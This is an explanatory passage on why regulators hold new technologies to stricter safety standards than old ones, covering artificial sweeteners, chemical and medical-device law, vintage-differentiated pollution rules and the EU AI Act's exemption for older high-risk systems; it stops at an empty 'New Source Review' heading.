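# Stricter safety standards for new technologies than for old ones, and how much harm to accept from AI

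## What is a stricter standard for new technologies?

Governments often hold a new product or process to a stricter safety rule than an old one that does similar harm. An old coal-fired power station may run for decades under looser limits than a new one must meet. This pattern is an old-new asymmetry, and a source of harm already in use when a rule is made is an incumbent hazard. Critics hold that the asymmetry keeps dangerous old things in use by shutting out safer replacements. Defenders answer that people understand new hazards less well, and can stop them more easily before anyone depends on them. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer then clerking at the US Supreme Court, made the critics' case in 1983, with a choice among three artificial sweeteners as one of his examples.

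### Cyclamate, saccharin and aspartame

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, pointed out that the United States had banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada had done the opposite. He concluded that one country had banned the safer sweetener and kept the more hazardous one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not find out which, because the law did not let it compare the two. It also could not have approved aspartame, the newest of the three, merely for being safer than saccharin, because aspartame had to meet a fixed level of safety.

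Canada restricted both saccharin and cyclamate, so its policy was not quite the mirror image that Huber described. According to Health Canada's *Information Document on the Proposal to Reinstate Saccharin*, the government took saccharin off its list of food additives in the late 1970s but still allowed its sale as a table-top sweetener for people who had to cut calories. The Government of Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations* (2006) required a label on cyclamate telling buyers to use it only on a physician's advice. In the United States, the FDA proposed to restrict saccharin in 1977, but Congress stopped the agency after a public outcry. Cummings (1984), in *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners*, a thesis funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, attributed the outcry to saccharin being the only sweetener left.

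According to Cummings, research by 1984 had nearly cleared cyclamate and strengthened the case against saccharin. The case against saccharin has since been refuted. Health Canada explained that rats developed bladder tumours only when saccharin made up at least 3% of their diet from birth, and that the tumours resulted from a crystal deposit that forms in rat urine but not in human urine. High doses of a vitamin C salt had the same effect in rats. Canada readmitted saccharin to foods in 2014. In 2024, the European Food Safety Authority's *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* raised the safe daily intake from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

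The evidence on cyclamate is less settled. An FDA cancer committee concluded in 1984 that it does not cause cancer, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (1999), judged the evidence inadequate to classify it. The consumer group CSPI still advises people to avoid it, because animal studies suggest that it may strengthen other carcinogens and harm the testes. Europe permits it, and Lodi (2026), in *Update on the Re-evaluation of Sweeteners*, expects EFSA to finish a new assessment by June 2027. It is still banned in the United States (FDA, *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food*).

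So nobody can now say with confidence that either country chose the more dangerous sweetener. Huber's best-known example therefore doesn't show that a ban made anyone sicker, though it does illustrate his legal point that the FDA had no authority to consider which sweetener was more dangerous.

His complaint of "ten years of delay" over aspartame also needs a qualification, because some of that time was spent checking whether the evidence could be trusted. According to the FDA's chronology, the agency approved aspartame in July 1974, seventeen months after it took up the petition from the manufacturer, G.D. Searle. It suspended the approval in December 1975 because investigators had found some of Searle's studies questionable. Audits and a scientific board of inquiry then took up much of the time until 1981, when the commissioner allowed sales.

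### Screening and standard setting

Cyclamate, a food additive, had been in use for years when FDA banned it. Before 1958, according to FDA's *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980), a company could put an additive into food without demonstrating anything in advance, and the agency had to prove a hazard to stop it. This is standard setting, the regulation of products already in use, in which the agency must show that the harm justifies a rule. In 1958 Congress moved additives to screening, in which a product needs advance approval and the applicant must show that it is safe enough.

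Congress made an exception for ingredients that experts generally recognised as safe. For those in use before 1958, experience from common use could count as proof of safety. This was partly grandfathering, which exempts existing things from a rule that applies to later ones. Grandfathering is a form of vintage-differentiated regulation, in which a rule's strictness depends on when the regulated thing entered use. An old product can become legally new by losing its exemption. Cyclamate, on sale since 1951, was on the FDA's exempt list. Then its maker, Abbott Laboratories, commissioned a study in which eight of 60 rats developed bladder tumours after two years on a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. The FDA struck cyclamate from the list in 1969, and Abbott had to seek approval for it as if it were a new additive.

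The FDA finally refused the application in 1980. The commissioner could have found cyclamate safe, unsafe, or of uncertain safety, and only a finding of safety permits approval. Abbott had to establish a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, but several studies suggested that cyclamate caused cancer and genetic damage, so the commissioner found its safety uncertain. Because the studies did not prove that it caused cancer, the commissioner did not invoke the Delaney clause, which forbids any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Huber's remark that the FDA had found both sweeteners carcinogenic is therefore wrong about the 1980 decision. Under the law before 1958, cyclamate would probably have stayed on the market despite the same evidence.

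### Three asymmetries, and two meanings of "old"

Cyclamate failed because of an asymmetry in the burden of proof. That asymmetry matters only when people are unsure how dangerous a product is. Huber's clearest illustration is the Supreme Court's benzene case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for American workplaces, had begun to treat any chemical that caused cancer in test animals as unsafe unless employers could prove otherwise. The Court rejected this approach and required OSHA to demonstrate a "significant risk" first.

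A law can also allow more harm from an old hazard than from a new one, whoever carries the burden of proof. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an OSHA limit on cotton dust under which the agency estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still suffer from byssinosis (a lung disease), a level of harm that would keep any food additive from being approved.

Regulators also treated cost differently for old and new technologies. Cost kept OSHA from setting a tighter cotton-dust limit. Its limits had to be "feasible", which the Court took to mean that the capital they required would not threaten the industry as a whole. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed new reactors, had no duty to consider what a refusal would cost, and Huber thought it might not even be allowed to. Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and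 the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker won't submit it for review, however safe it is.

These differences often occur together, but a legislature can adopt one without the others. For example, it could require a company to prove that its new product is no more dangerous than those already on sale. The company would then bear the whole burden of proof, but its product would be held to the same limit on risk as existing ones.

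"Old" is also ambiguous. It can mean an old unit of a known technology, such as a 1960s coal plant, which should be compared with a coal plant built today. It can also mean an old kind of technology, such as coal power, which should be compared with a different kind, such as nuclear power. Huber drew examples from both, but the reasons for treating old and new differently in one case do not apply to the other. Engineers understand a new coal plant about as well as an old one, so ignorance cannot justify a stricter rule for the new plant. The usual reason is that cleaning up an existing plant costs more than building a clean one. Engineers may understand a new kind of technology less well than an old one, and its harms may also differ in type, which makes the two harder to compare.

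### Absolute and comparative standards

Acceptable risk is the level of risk at which a decision-maker allows an activity. An absolute standard sets that level regardless of what the product replaces, as American food law did for aspartame. A comparative standard sets it relative to what the product replaces, as Huber wanted. Any comparison needs a baseline, the situation we compare the technology's harm against. The marginal risk is the risk with the technology minus the risk at the baseline.

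Suppose an old sweetener causes 10 cancers a year per million users, a new one causes 2, and the absolute limit is 1. A regulator applying the limit rejects the new sweetener, and the old one continues to cause 10. If all the new sweetener's users would have switched from the old one, approval would have had a marginal risk of 2 − 10 = −8, meaning eight fewer cancers a year per million users. This is called substitution, because the new product's risk replaces the old one's instead of adding to it. If none of the new sweetener's users had previously used a sweetener, approval would add 2 cancers a year per million users. More generally, if a share *s* of the new sweetener's users come from the old one, the marginal risk is 2 − 10*s*, so approval lowers the total number of cancers if more than a fifth of them switched. A comparative standard therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how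 many users will switch.

### The two errors

A regulator can err by admitting a harmful product or by excluding a beneficial one. With the same evidence, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. The cyclamate hearings included an argument about this trade-off. Abbott wanted the FDA to count an animal study as evidence of cancer only if chance alone would produce a difference that large between treated and untreated animals less than 5 percent of the time. In the FDA's example, five tumours among 100 treated animals and none among 100 untreated ones would pass that test (3 percent), but four tumours would fail it (6.1 percent). Donald Kennedy, the FDA commissioner in 1979, replied that the cut-off was a custom of scientists, who worry most about announcing effects that don't exist. He argued that a regulator has more reason to worry about wrongly declaring a study negative,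 because the result could be "the widespread marketing of a carcinogen".

Huber worried about the opposite mistake, keeping out good products. When a regulator admits a bad product, there may be lawsuits and injured patients whom newspapers can name. When it keeps out a good one, most of the people who would have benefited never learn what they missed. His example was drugs that American patients received years after patients elsewhere. The delay harmed those who missed treatment, but when one of them died, a doctor would record the disease as the cause of death. Companies also complain little if they can see in advance that a field is closed and stay out of it.

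The contrast is weaker for some hazards than Huber acknowledged. If a sweetener slightly raises the rate of a common cancer thirty years later, no patient can tell that the sweetener caused their illness, so the people harmed by approving it are as hard to identify as those harmed when a useful product is refused. That is one reason lawmakers wanted proof of safety before approval for food additives in particular.

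### Huber's argument and the objections to it

Huber wrote as an open critic of regulation, in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that federal safety rules obstruct innovation and often worsen the hazards they are meant to reduce. He started from the premise that everything carries some risk and that voters want less of it. In his account, legislators look for cheap ways to reduce it. Regulating an old hazard costs visible money and angers both an industry and its customers, whereas keeping out a new one only forgoes benefits that nobody has yet enjoyed. So legislators screen new hazards and set standards for old ones, and the screening is stricter and less sensitive to cost. But most new products, Huber argued, replace something more dangerous. If regulators exclude them or make them expensive, people keep using the old product, and total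 harm rises.

Huber gave the example of plastic bottles. The FDA banned bottles made of acrylonitrile because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, but it had no power to consider the danger of glass bottles, which by his account had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year by exploding. He proposed that one agency regulate products that do the same job, using roughly uniform criteria and the old risk as the benchmark. A single agency would then oversee both coal and nuclear power.

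The argument depends mostly on the claim that new products replace old ones and are safer. Huber called new technologies "almost uniformly safer", which he softened to "on average" in a later chapter, *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*. His main evidence was that life had been growing safer. But many of the products behind that trend had passed screening, so we can't tell from their record how safe the rejected ones would have been.

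Nor did the sweeteners replace one another as neatly as the argument requires. Cummings reproduced US Department of Agriculture figures for consumption per person, in pounds of sugar equivalent:

| Year | Cyclamate | Saccharin | Aspartame | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1968 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 1970 | 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 1971 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1981 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
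| 1983 | 0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

After the cyclamate ban, a rise in saccharin consumption made up only part of the loss, and a year later saccharin consumption was almost back to its earlier level. It did not fall at all when aspartame arrived. On these figures, people at first used aspartame in addition to saccharin, though Huber had offered the two as an example of substitution. Aspartame may have displaced sugar, which the table leaves out, and two or three years is a short time to judge by.

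Huber considered two objections to comparing risks. One was that risks cannot be measured, so agencies should distrust experts' probabilities and regulate by the worst conceivable harm. He dismissed this as "intellectual rubbish" because nobody can rationally control what they cannot measure. His dismissal is too quick, because an agency can require a containment vessel or a small trial without knowing the odds of an accident. Measurement is also uneven, since an old hazard often has a casualty record while a new one has only models and animal tests. Huber's confidence that one of two sweeteners was more hazardous rested on evidence of the kind available for new hazards, and it did not last.

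The other objection, which Huber took more seriously, was that different kinds of risk cannot be compared on a single scale. People may dread cancer more than other deaths, or mind a rare catastrophe more than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. Some hazards come with jobs, some invite sabotage, and rules shift wealth from one group to another. Huber answered that an agency with limited resources would be paralysed if it had to weigh all this, and that under the existing rules paralysis keeps new risks out and leaves old ones in place. He granted that there might be good political reasons to resist some technologies, but wanted politicians to argue about them elsewhere while safety agencies considered only total risk. This is a strong argument about what agencies can manage in practice, but it does not remove the difficulty. An agency that adds up risks must still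 decide how many injuries from bursting glass count for as much as one death from cancer, and it cannot settle that by measuring the risks.

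## How do laws treat old and new hazards differently?

American food law favoured additives that were in common use before 1958. Laws on industrial chemicals, medical devices and artificial intelligence also favour older products, but they define "old" differently. This favourable treatment ends after a few years under some laws and is permanent under others.

### Industrial chemicals in the United States

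The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in October 1976, covers industrial chemicals but not pesticides, food additives, drugs or medical devices. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021), a summary written for Congress, describes how the Act treats old and new chemicals differently. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals in commerce, which began with about 60,000 that companies reported soon after the Act passed. Companies could go on making these "existing" chemicals, but anyone who wants to make a chemical that is not on the inventory must notify the EPA at least 90 days before production starts. The chemical joins the inventory once production begins, and more than 26,000 had been added this way by 2021.

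To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk". By 2021 the agency had restricted few of the chemicals in use before 1976. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out much of the ban in 1991, holding that the EPA had to weigh the costs of a restriction before calling a risk unreasonable. The agency did not complete a ban on chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies imported, until March 2024.

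The law was less strict about new chemicals than about food additives. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future notes in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* that the 1976 law, TSCA, required no minimum safety data with the notice. If the EPA did nothing within 90 days, the company could go ahead. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) contrasts this with drug law, which requires the maker to prove that a drug is safe. TSCA let the EPA review new chemicals in advance but left the burden of proof with the agency, so it fell somewhere between Huber's categories of screening and standard setting.

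Even this mild difference had a large effect on what the EPA did. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted to it, or about 11 percent. Of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979, it had required tests on fewer than 200 and had limited or banned five. The two sets of actions were not equally severe, because many of those on new chemicals were negotiated conditions, not bans. The EPA also spent most of its TSCA effort from 1976 to 2016 on new-chemical notices, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, so the figures don't show which group was more dangerous.

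Congress reformed the law in June 2016. An analysis on JD Supra explains that the EPA must now review every new chemical and, without considering cost, make one of three findings: the chemical presents an unreasonable risk; it may present one, or there is too little information to judge; or it is unlikely to present one. The company can proceed without restrictions only after the third finding, which makes the process much closer to screening.

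The reform also tightened the rules for existing chemicals. The EPA must choose chemicals for evaluation, judge their risks without regard to cost, and restrict those whose risks it finds unreasonable, though it must consider cost when choosing the restriction. It can also order companies to run tests, whereas it previously had to issue a formal rule or negotiate an agreement. But the law requires only about 20 evaluations at a time, each taking roughly three years, and more than 41,000 chemicals on the inventory are in active use. At that minimum pace, the EPA would need about 6,000 years to evaluate them all, although it can set aside those it considers a low priority.

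The EPA can also treat an old chemical as new for particular uses. If it declares a use to be a "significant new use", companies must notify the agency before they begin that use. In April 2019 it applied this rule only to uses of asbestos that companies had abandoned, so that nobody could resume them without a review.

Critics of the reformed law now focus on the review of new chemicals. In March 2026, a Senate committee held a hearing on draft changes to the law. The committee called the review process "both uncertain and costly" and said that it discouraged innovative chemicals, according to a summary of the draft quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. The draft would also have given the EPA another 20 years of power to charge companies fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling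 EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). With elections approaching, Congress put off the changes and extended the fees only to December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

### Food ingredients and medical devices

The exemption for food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" is broader than grandfathering because it also covers ingredients introduced after 1958. A newer ingredient can qualify if experts judge it safe based on scientific studies, and its maker may decide for itself that it qualifies. A 2016 FDA rule left companies free not to tell the agency about such a decision. So a company can either ask the FDA to approve a new ingredient as an additive or conclude, on its own experts' advice, that it needs no approval. In March 2025 the US health secretary directed the FDA to explore ending the second option.

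A separate exemption in the 1958 law, based entirely on age, covers substances that the FDA or the Department of Agriculture had approved for a particular use before September 1958. Sodium nitrite, which meat producers use to cure bacon, is one of them. These substances are not legally "food additives", so the Delaney clause does not apply to them.

Congress made the rules for a new medical device depend on its similarity to older ones. When the Medical Device Amendments took effect on May 28, 1976, devices already on sale could stay on the market. A later device that is unlike anything on the market falls by default into the highest risk class, and its maker must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. A maker can avoid this by notifying the FDA, under section 510(k) of the food and drug law, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale.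 The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If it works differently, the maker must supply data showing that it is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the average FDA review of a medical device at 1,200 hours for a full application and 20 hours for a 510(k) notice. It also observed that the shorter review focused on equivalence to an existing device, not on safety. A device cleared this way can serve as the comparison for the next one, so a series of small changes can produce a device very different from a 1976 device that nobody ever tested. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route could not assure safety and recommended replacing it. Congress had expected the FDA to eventually require full applications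 for the riskiest types of old device too, but in 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had not finished doing so.

The 510(k) route is a comparative standard, broadly like the one Huber wanted, but it compares a new device with an old device of the same kind. Regulators check whether a new hip joint is as safe as an earlier hip joint, and they cannot give credit to a radically different treatment for being safer than both. The law is therefore lenient towards recent products that resemble old ones and strict towards unfamiliar ones, which gives companies a reason to make their devices look familiar.

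### The European Union's demand for data on old chemicals

Europe once distinguished between old and new chemicals more sharply than the United States did. From September 1981, companies had to notify the authorities of new chemicals and test them, starting at a volume of only 10 kilograms a year. About 100,000 substances already on the market were exempt from these tests. In a 2001 white paper, *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy*, the European Commission estimated that these older substances made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold. It also thought the testing rule had held back the development of new chemicals.

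REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, ended most of this difference. Under its principle of "no data, no market", any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year, old or new, must register it with data on its hazards. Companies had to register new substances before selling them, but had staged deadlines for old ones: 2010 for volumes of 1,000 tonnes or more and for some especially hazardous substances, 2013 for 100 tonnes or more, and 2018 for one tonne or more. They could still register many low-volume old substances with less information than a new one required.

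REACH changed who had to produce the evidence about old chemicals, but it did not make companies prove that every chemical is safe. For most restrictions, the authorities must still find an unacceptable risk, and they apply that test to old and new substances alike. They continue to add restrictions one by one, such as the limit on 2,4-dinitrotoluene in manufactured articles in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026). REACH also showed that a legislature can demand evidence about old chemicals without taking tens of thousands of products off the market at once.

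### Do agencies regulate new hazards more strictly?

The text of a law does not settle how strictly an agency regulates, and few studies have tested agencies' behavior statistically. The best known is *Synthetic Risks, Risk Potency, and Carcinogen Regulation* (1998), by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Jahn Hakes, which compared synthetic carcinogens with natural ones. Viscusi and Hakes took more than 350 chemicals tested for causing cancer and estimated what made a federal agency more likely to regulate one. They allowed for differences in potency (how much cancer a given dose causes) and in other health risks.

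Synthetic chemicals were significantly more likely to face regulation, but the FDA accounted for the difference. The EPA was more likely to regulate more potent chemicals, and OSHA, the workplace regulator, showed the same pattern less clearly. The FDA was less likely to regulate more potent chemicals. Viscusi and Hakes concluded that the FDA targeted synthetic chemicals with relatively small cancer risks, while the EPA had behaved more sensibly than its critics claimed.

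Viscusi's earlier *Carcinogen Regulation* (1995) found that the severity of a risk played "a very small role" in decisions to regulate, which depended instead on whether the chemical was synthetic. The later study suggests that this was too sweeping a description of all three agencies.

The FDA's stricter treatment of synthetic chemicals may be due more to its statute than to its officials. American law prohibits food containing an *added* substance that "may" make it harmful, but allows a natural component unless the amount would "ordinarily" do so. The Delaney clause also applies regardless of how potent a carcinogen is. Officials who applied these rules without prejudice against synthetic chemicals would still regulate more of them than natural ones.

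Synthetic also doesn't mean new. Chemists discovered the synthetic sweetener saccharin in 1879, and a natural plant extract can be new to the food supply. The study is therefore evidence of a bias against synthetic chemicals, which are often new, but it doesn't show that agencies would treat two synthetic chemicals differently because one arrived later. The GAO's counts compare old chemicals with new ones but don't adjust for how dangerous the chemicals were. A proper test would need to do both, which neither study does.

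### Why legislators exempt what already exists

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviewed the reasons for exempting old sources in American environmental law, some of which are respectable. Pollution controls usually cost more to add to an old plant than to build into a new one, so a rule that covers only new plants may reduce pollution more per dollar, at least in the short term. It also seems unfair to change the rules after someone has built a plant in compliance with them. But a company that must meet the stricter rule may reply that competing with exempt rivals is unfair too.

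Existing companies also have a financial interest in strict rules for newcomers. Suppose every plant in an industry produces at an average cost of $10 a unit and sells at $10. A pollution limit then forces each plant to produce less, which raises the price to $13 but average cost only to $11. Each plant now earns $2 a unit, and that profit would normally attract new plants until the price fell. But if new plants face a stricter rule and cannot produce for less than $13, none will enter and the profit will last. Existing companies may therefore support the regulation as a whole, even though it raises their costs. Those with no plans to expand gain most, because the stricter rule also holds back competitors that want to build new plants.

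Legislators also have reasons to set stricter rules for new sources than for existing ones. The owners and workers of an existing plant know that a costly rule could close it, and they can vote. People who might have worked at an unbuilt plant don't know that the rule has affected them. Stavins cites Californian car owners, who in the 1960s successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to the cars they already had. Future buyers of new cars were not organised in this way, and they later paid for the controls in the purchase price without noticing. Environmental groups often supported strict rules for new sources as a sign of progress.

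This account is plausible, but much of it is economic theory with a few examples, and it doesn't measure how much each motive mattered. The cases above suggest that the mix of motives varies. Retrofit cost cannot explain why TSCA let old chemicals go untested, because an animal study costs about the same for a chemical from 1950 as for one from 2020. The number of old chemicals is a better explanation. An agency can review new ones as they arrive, but in 1976 the EPA could not have reviewed 60,000 at once. REACH reduced that problem by spreading the deadlines over a decade and making companies assemble the data. The burden on regulators can therefore justify a delay for old products more easily than a permanent exemption.

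### New industries that regulators left alone

The critics' claim that the state blocks new technologies while sparing old ones doesn't fit every industry. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argued that American agencies predictably act too late on new technologies. Before it issues a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, answer substantial objections, show that the benefits justify the costs, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. This takes evidence that doesn't yet exist for a new technology, so the agency waits. Meanwhile the industry grows, acquires customers and lobbyists, and becomes a normal part of life. By the time the evidence would support a rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

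Wansley's examples were fracking (the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid), electronic cigarettes and, more tentatively, driverless cars. He acknowledged that these cases could not prove his general claim. He chose them because regulation was slow, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is. He also saw that the political opportunity to regulate well could also be lost if one notorious crash turned the public against driverless cars before good rules existed. He proposed letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky new technology while they ran controlled experiments with it. He did not recommend this for catastrophic risks, where experiments might be impossible or unethical, or for harms that take decades to appear.

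Wansley and Huber were mostly describing products in different legal categories. A new drug or food additive needs permission, so if the agency lacks evidence, the product stays off the market. A car needs no advance approval in the United States. Its maker certifies that it meets federal standards, and if no standard deals with driverless operation, the agency has to write one. If the agency lacks the evidence to do so, the technology stays on the market. Whether uncertainty keeps a new technology off the market therefore depends on whether the legislature had already required advance approval for that kind of product.

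Electronic cigarettes fit both Wansley's complaint and Huber's, because they went from almost no federal safety regulation to a stricter rule than applies to the cigarettes they compete with. Under the 2009 tobacco law, a tobacco product needs the FDA's authorisation unless it was on the American market on February 15, 2007, which exempts conventional cigarettes on sale that day. The FDA did not bring most electronic cigarettes under the law until 2016, when millions of people already used them. It let those already on sale remain while it considered their makers' applications.

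It is also hard to find a general pattern by comparing countries. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, argued that a few prominent disputes had created a stereotype in which Europe demands proof of safety from new technologies while the United States waits for proof of harm. Europe was stricter in two of those disputes, over genetically modified food and hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and the risk of spreading mad cow disease through donated blood. Fine-particle pollution comes largely from old technologies, so American regulators were not sparing old hazards in that case.

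Wiener also selected his examples rather than sampling them at random, but he later joined James Hammitt and others in a more systematic test, *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the period. They found some evidence that Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the most common trend for an individual risk was no change. The study didn't compare old hazards with new ones, so it neither confirms nor refutes an asymmetry between them. It shows how misleading a few famous cases can be, which is a reason to be careful with Huber's and Wansley's examples.

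### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also contains a grandfathering clause. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those duties begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, rewrote this clause and postponed the duties.

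| What the rule covers | Original start | Start now | What happens to earlier systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| Labelling of AI-generated content by the system's provider | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
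| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |

The exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for those intended for private users. The Act's prohibitions, such as the one on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, apply to systems of any age.

The exemption applies to a type and model of system, rather than to each copy. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company need only have lawfully put one unit on the market before the deadline. A company that in November 2027 releases a program for ranking job applicants may still sell copies to new private customers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk rules, provided it has not significantly changed the design. A competitor that releases a similar program in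 January 2028 must comply from the start. This is more generous than the usual treatment of power stations, where a new plant built to an old design counts as new.

A significant change in design ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full. The original Act treats this as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which includes changing the system's intended purpose. It is less clear how much retraining or replacement of an underlying model would count. Since companies revise software more often than they rebuild power stations, many exemptions may not last long. But the clause also gives companies a reason to delay improvements that would end their exemption.

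The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. It wanted the exemption to give providers enough time and to make the rules clear. The postponement will also exempt more systems. The exemption covers systems that reach the market before the duties start, so every hiring system that first reaches the market in the extra 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, will count as old.

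The Act also treats AI differently from the people whose work it does. It defines an AI system as machine-based, and its high-risk list includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The provider of a new applicant-ranking system will have to check its training data for bias, document how it works, make human oversight possible, reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The employer will have to appoint competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use. None of these duties applies when a recruiter ranks the same applications by hand.

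EU directives forbid discrimination in hiring based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics, whether a person or a program makes the choice. These laws are mostly enforced after the decision has been made. A rejected applicant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to prove that there was none. An employer that uses a new ranking system must comply with both the directives and the AI Act, while one that relies on a recruiter, or on an exempt older system, must comply only with the directives.

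## Does exempting old sources increase total harm?

An exempt plant goes on polluting as it did before. If Huber was right that strict rules for new products prolong the use of old ones, total pollution may even end up higher than with no rule at all. Stavins explained the theory behind this claim and reviewed the studies that had tested it by 2005.

### Why owners keep exempt equipment longer

A machine costs more to maintain as it ages, so its owner has reason to run it until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns that year after other running costs. A company buys a new machine only if the machine's lifetime earnings, after maintenance and other running costs, cover the purchase price. In a competitive industry, companies keep adding machines until those earnings only just cover the price.

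Suppose a machine earns $10 a year before maintenance, and its yearly maintenance cost rises by $1 for each year of age. The owner scraps it at age 10, when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. By then it has earned $100 and cost $50 to maintain, so, ignoring interest, a buyer breaks even at a price of $50. Now suppose a rule requires $22 of pollution controls on every new machine but exempts existing ones. Nobody will pay $72 for a machine that returns only $50 over its life. Fewer machines enter service, so the product becomes scarcer and its price rises until a machine earns $12 a year. A new machine then lasts 12 years, earns $144 and costs $72 to maintain, so it is worth buying again at $72. But the exempt machine now earns $12 a year too, so its owner keeps it until age 12 instead of 10.

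Stavins wrote the scrapping rule as *NR* − *C*(*T*) = *r*Π, where *NR* is yearly net revenue, *C*(*T*) is the yearly maintenance cost at the scrapping age *T*, *r* is the interest rate, and Π is the present value of the profits from an endless series of such machines. Keeping an old machine another year costs the owner *r*Π by delaying those profits. Competition drives Π to zero, leaving *NR* = *C*(*T*), so anything that raises *NR* also raises *T*.

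### How much delay cancels the benefit

Whether pollution rises depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose an old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, a new one 4, and a new one with controls 1. Without a rule, the owner would replace the old plant in year 10. Over 30 years, the totals are:

| Case | From the old plant | From the new plant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule, replacement in year 10 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
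| Rule, replacement in year 12 | 120 | 18 | 138 |
| Rule, replacement in year 20 | 200 | 10 | 210 |

Each year of delay adds 6 units of emissions, because the old plant runs in place of an uncontrolled new one. Each year after the replacement avoids 3 units, because the new plant has controls. Two years with the new plant therefore offset one year of delay. Over 30 years, total emissions are the same with or without the rule if it delays replacement to about year 16.7. Even with the short delay, cumulative emissions stay higher than they would have been without the rule until year 16. With replacement in year 20, they stay higher until year 40.

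If maintenance costs rose as steadily as they do for the hypothetical machine, controls would have to add $89 to the price of a $50 machine to delay replacement until year 16.7. If maintenance costs level off with age, a much cheaper rule could cause the same delay.

All these totals compare the rule with having no rule. The exemption looks worse compared with a rule that covers everyone. If the owner had to fit controls to the old plant at the start, and they worked as well there as on a new one, the 30-year total would be only 30 units, though the owner would have to pay for the retrofit.

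### Cars

The same effect occurs with cars on a shorter timescale. An owner scraps a broken car if repairing it costs more than the repair adds to its value. If a car is worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap, a $900 repair isn't worth making. When a pollution rule makes new cars more expensive, some buyers choose used ones instead, and the same car might sell for $1,200 in working order. The owner then has reason to repair it and put it back on the road.

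In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated how strongly prices affected new-car sales and scrapping in the United States, and combined this with an estimate of how much the 1981 emission standards added to the price of a car. Stavins reports that, by Gruenspecht's calculation, the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Compared with emissions without the standards, carbon monoxide was about 1 percent higher over the first four years and hydrocarbons up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides were lower from the start. After six years all three were lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbons 15 percent lower. Most of these figures are projections from a model, because the study dates from 1982.

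In 2001, Gruenspecht reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a Californian plan to make manufacturers sell some zero-emission cars. The plan would have made the average new car only slightly cleaner. Manufacturers would have spread its cost over all their cars, reducing new-car purchases by 2 to 3 percent, and he calculated that the extra pollution from older cars would more than cancel the gain. When a rule reduces pollution from each new car only slightly, even a short delay in replacing old cars is enough to increase total pollution.

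### New Source Review

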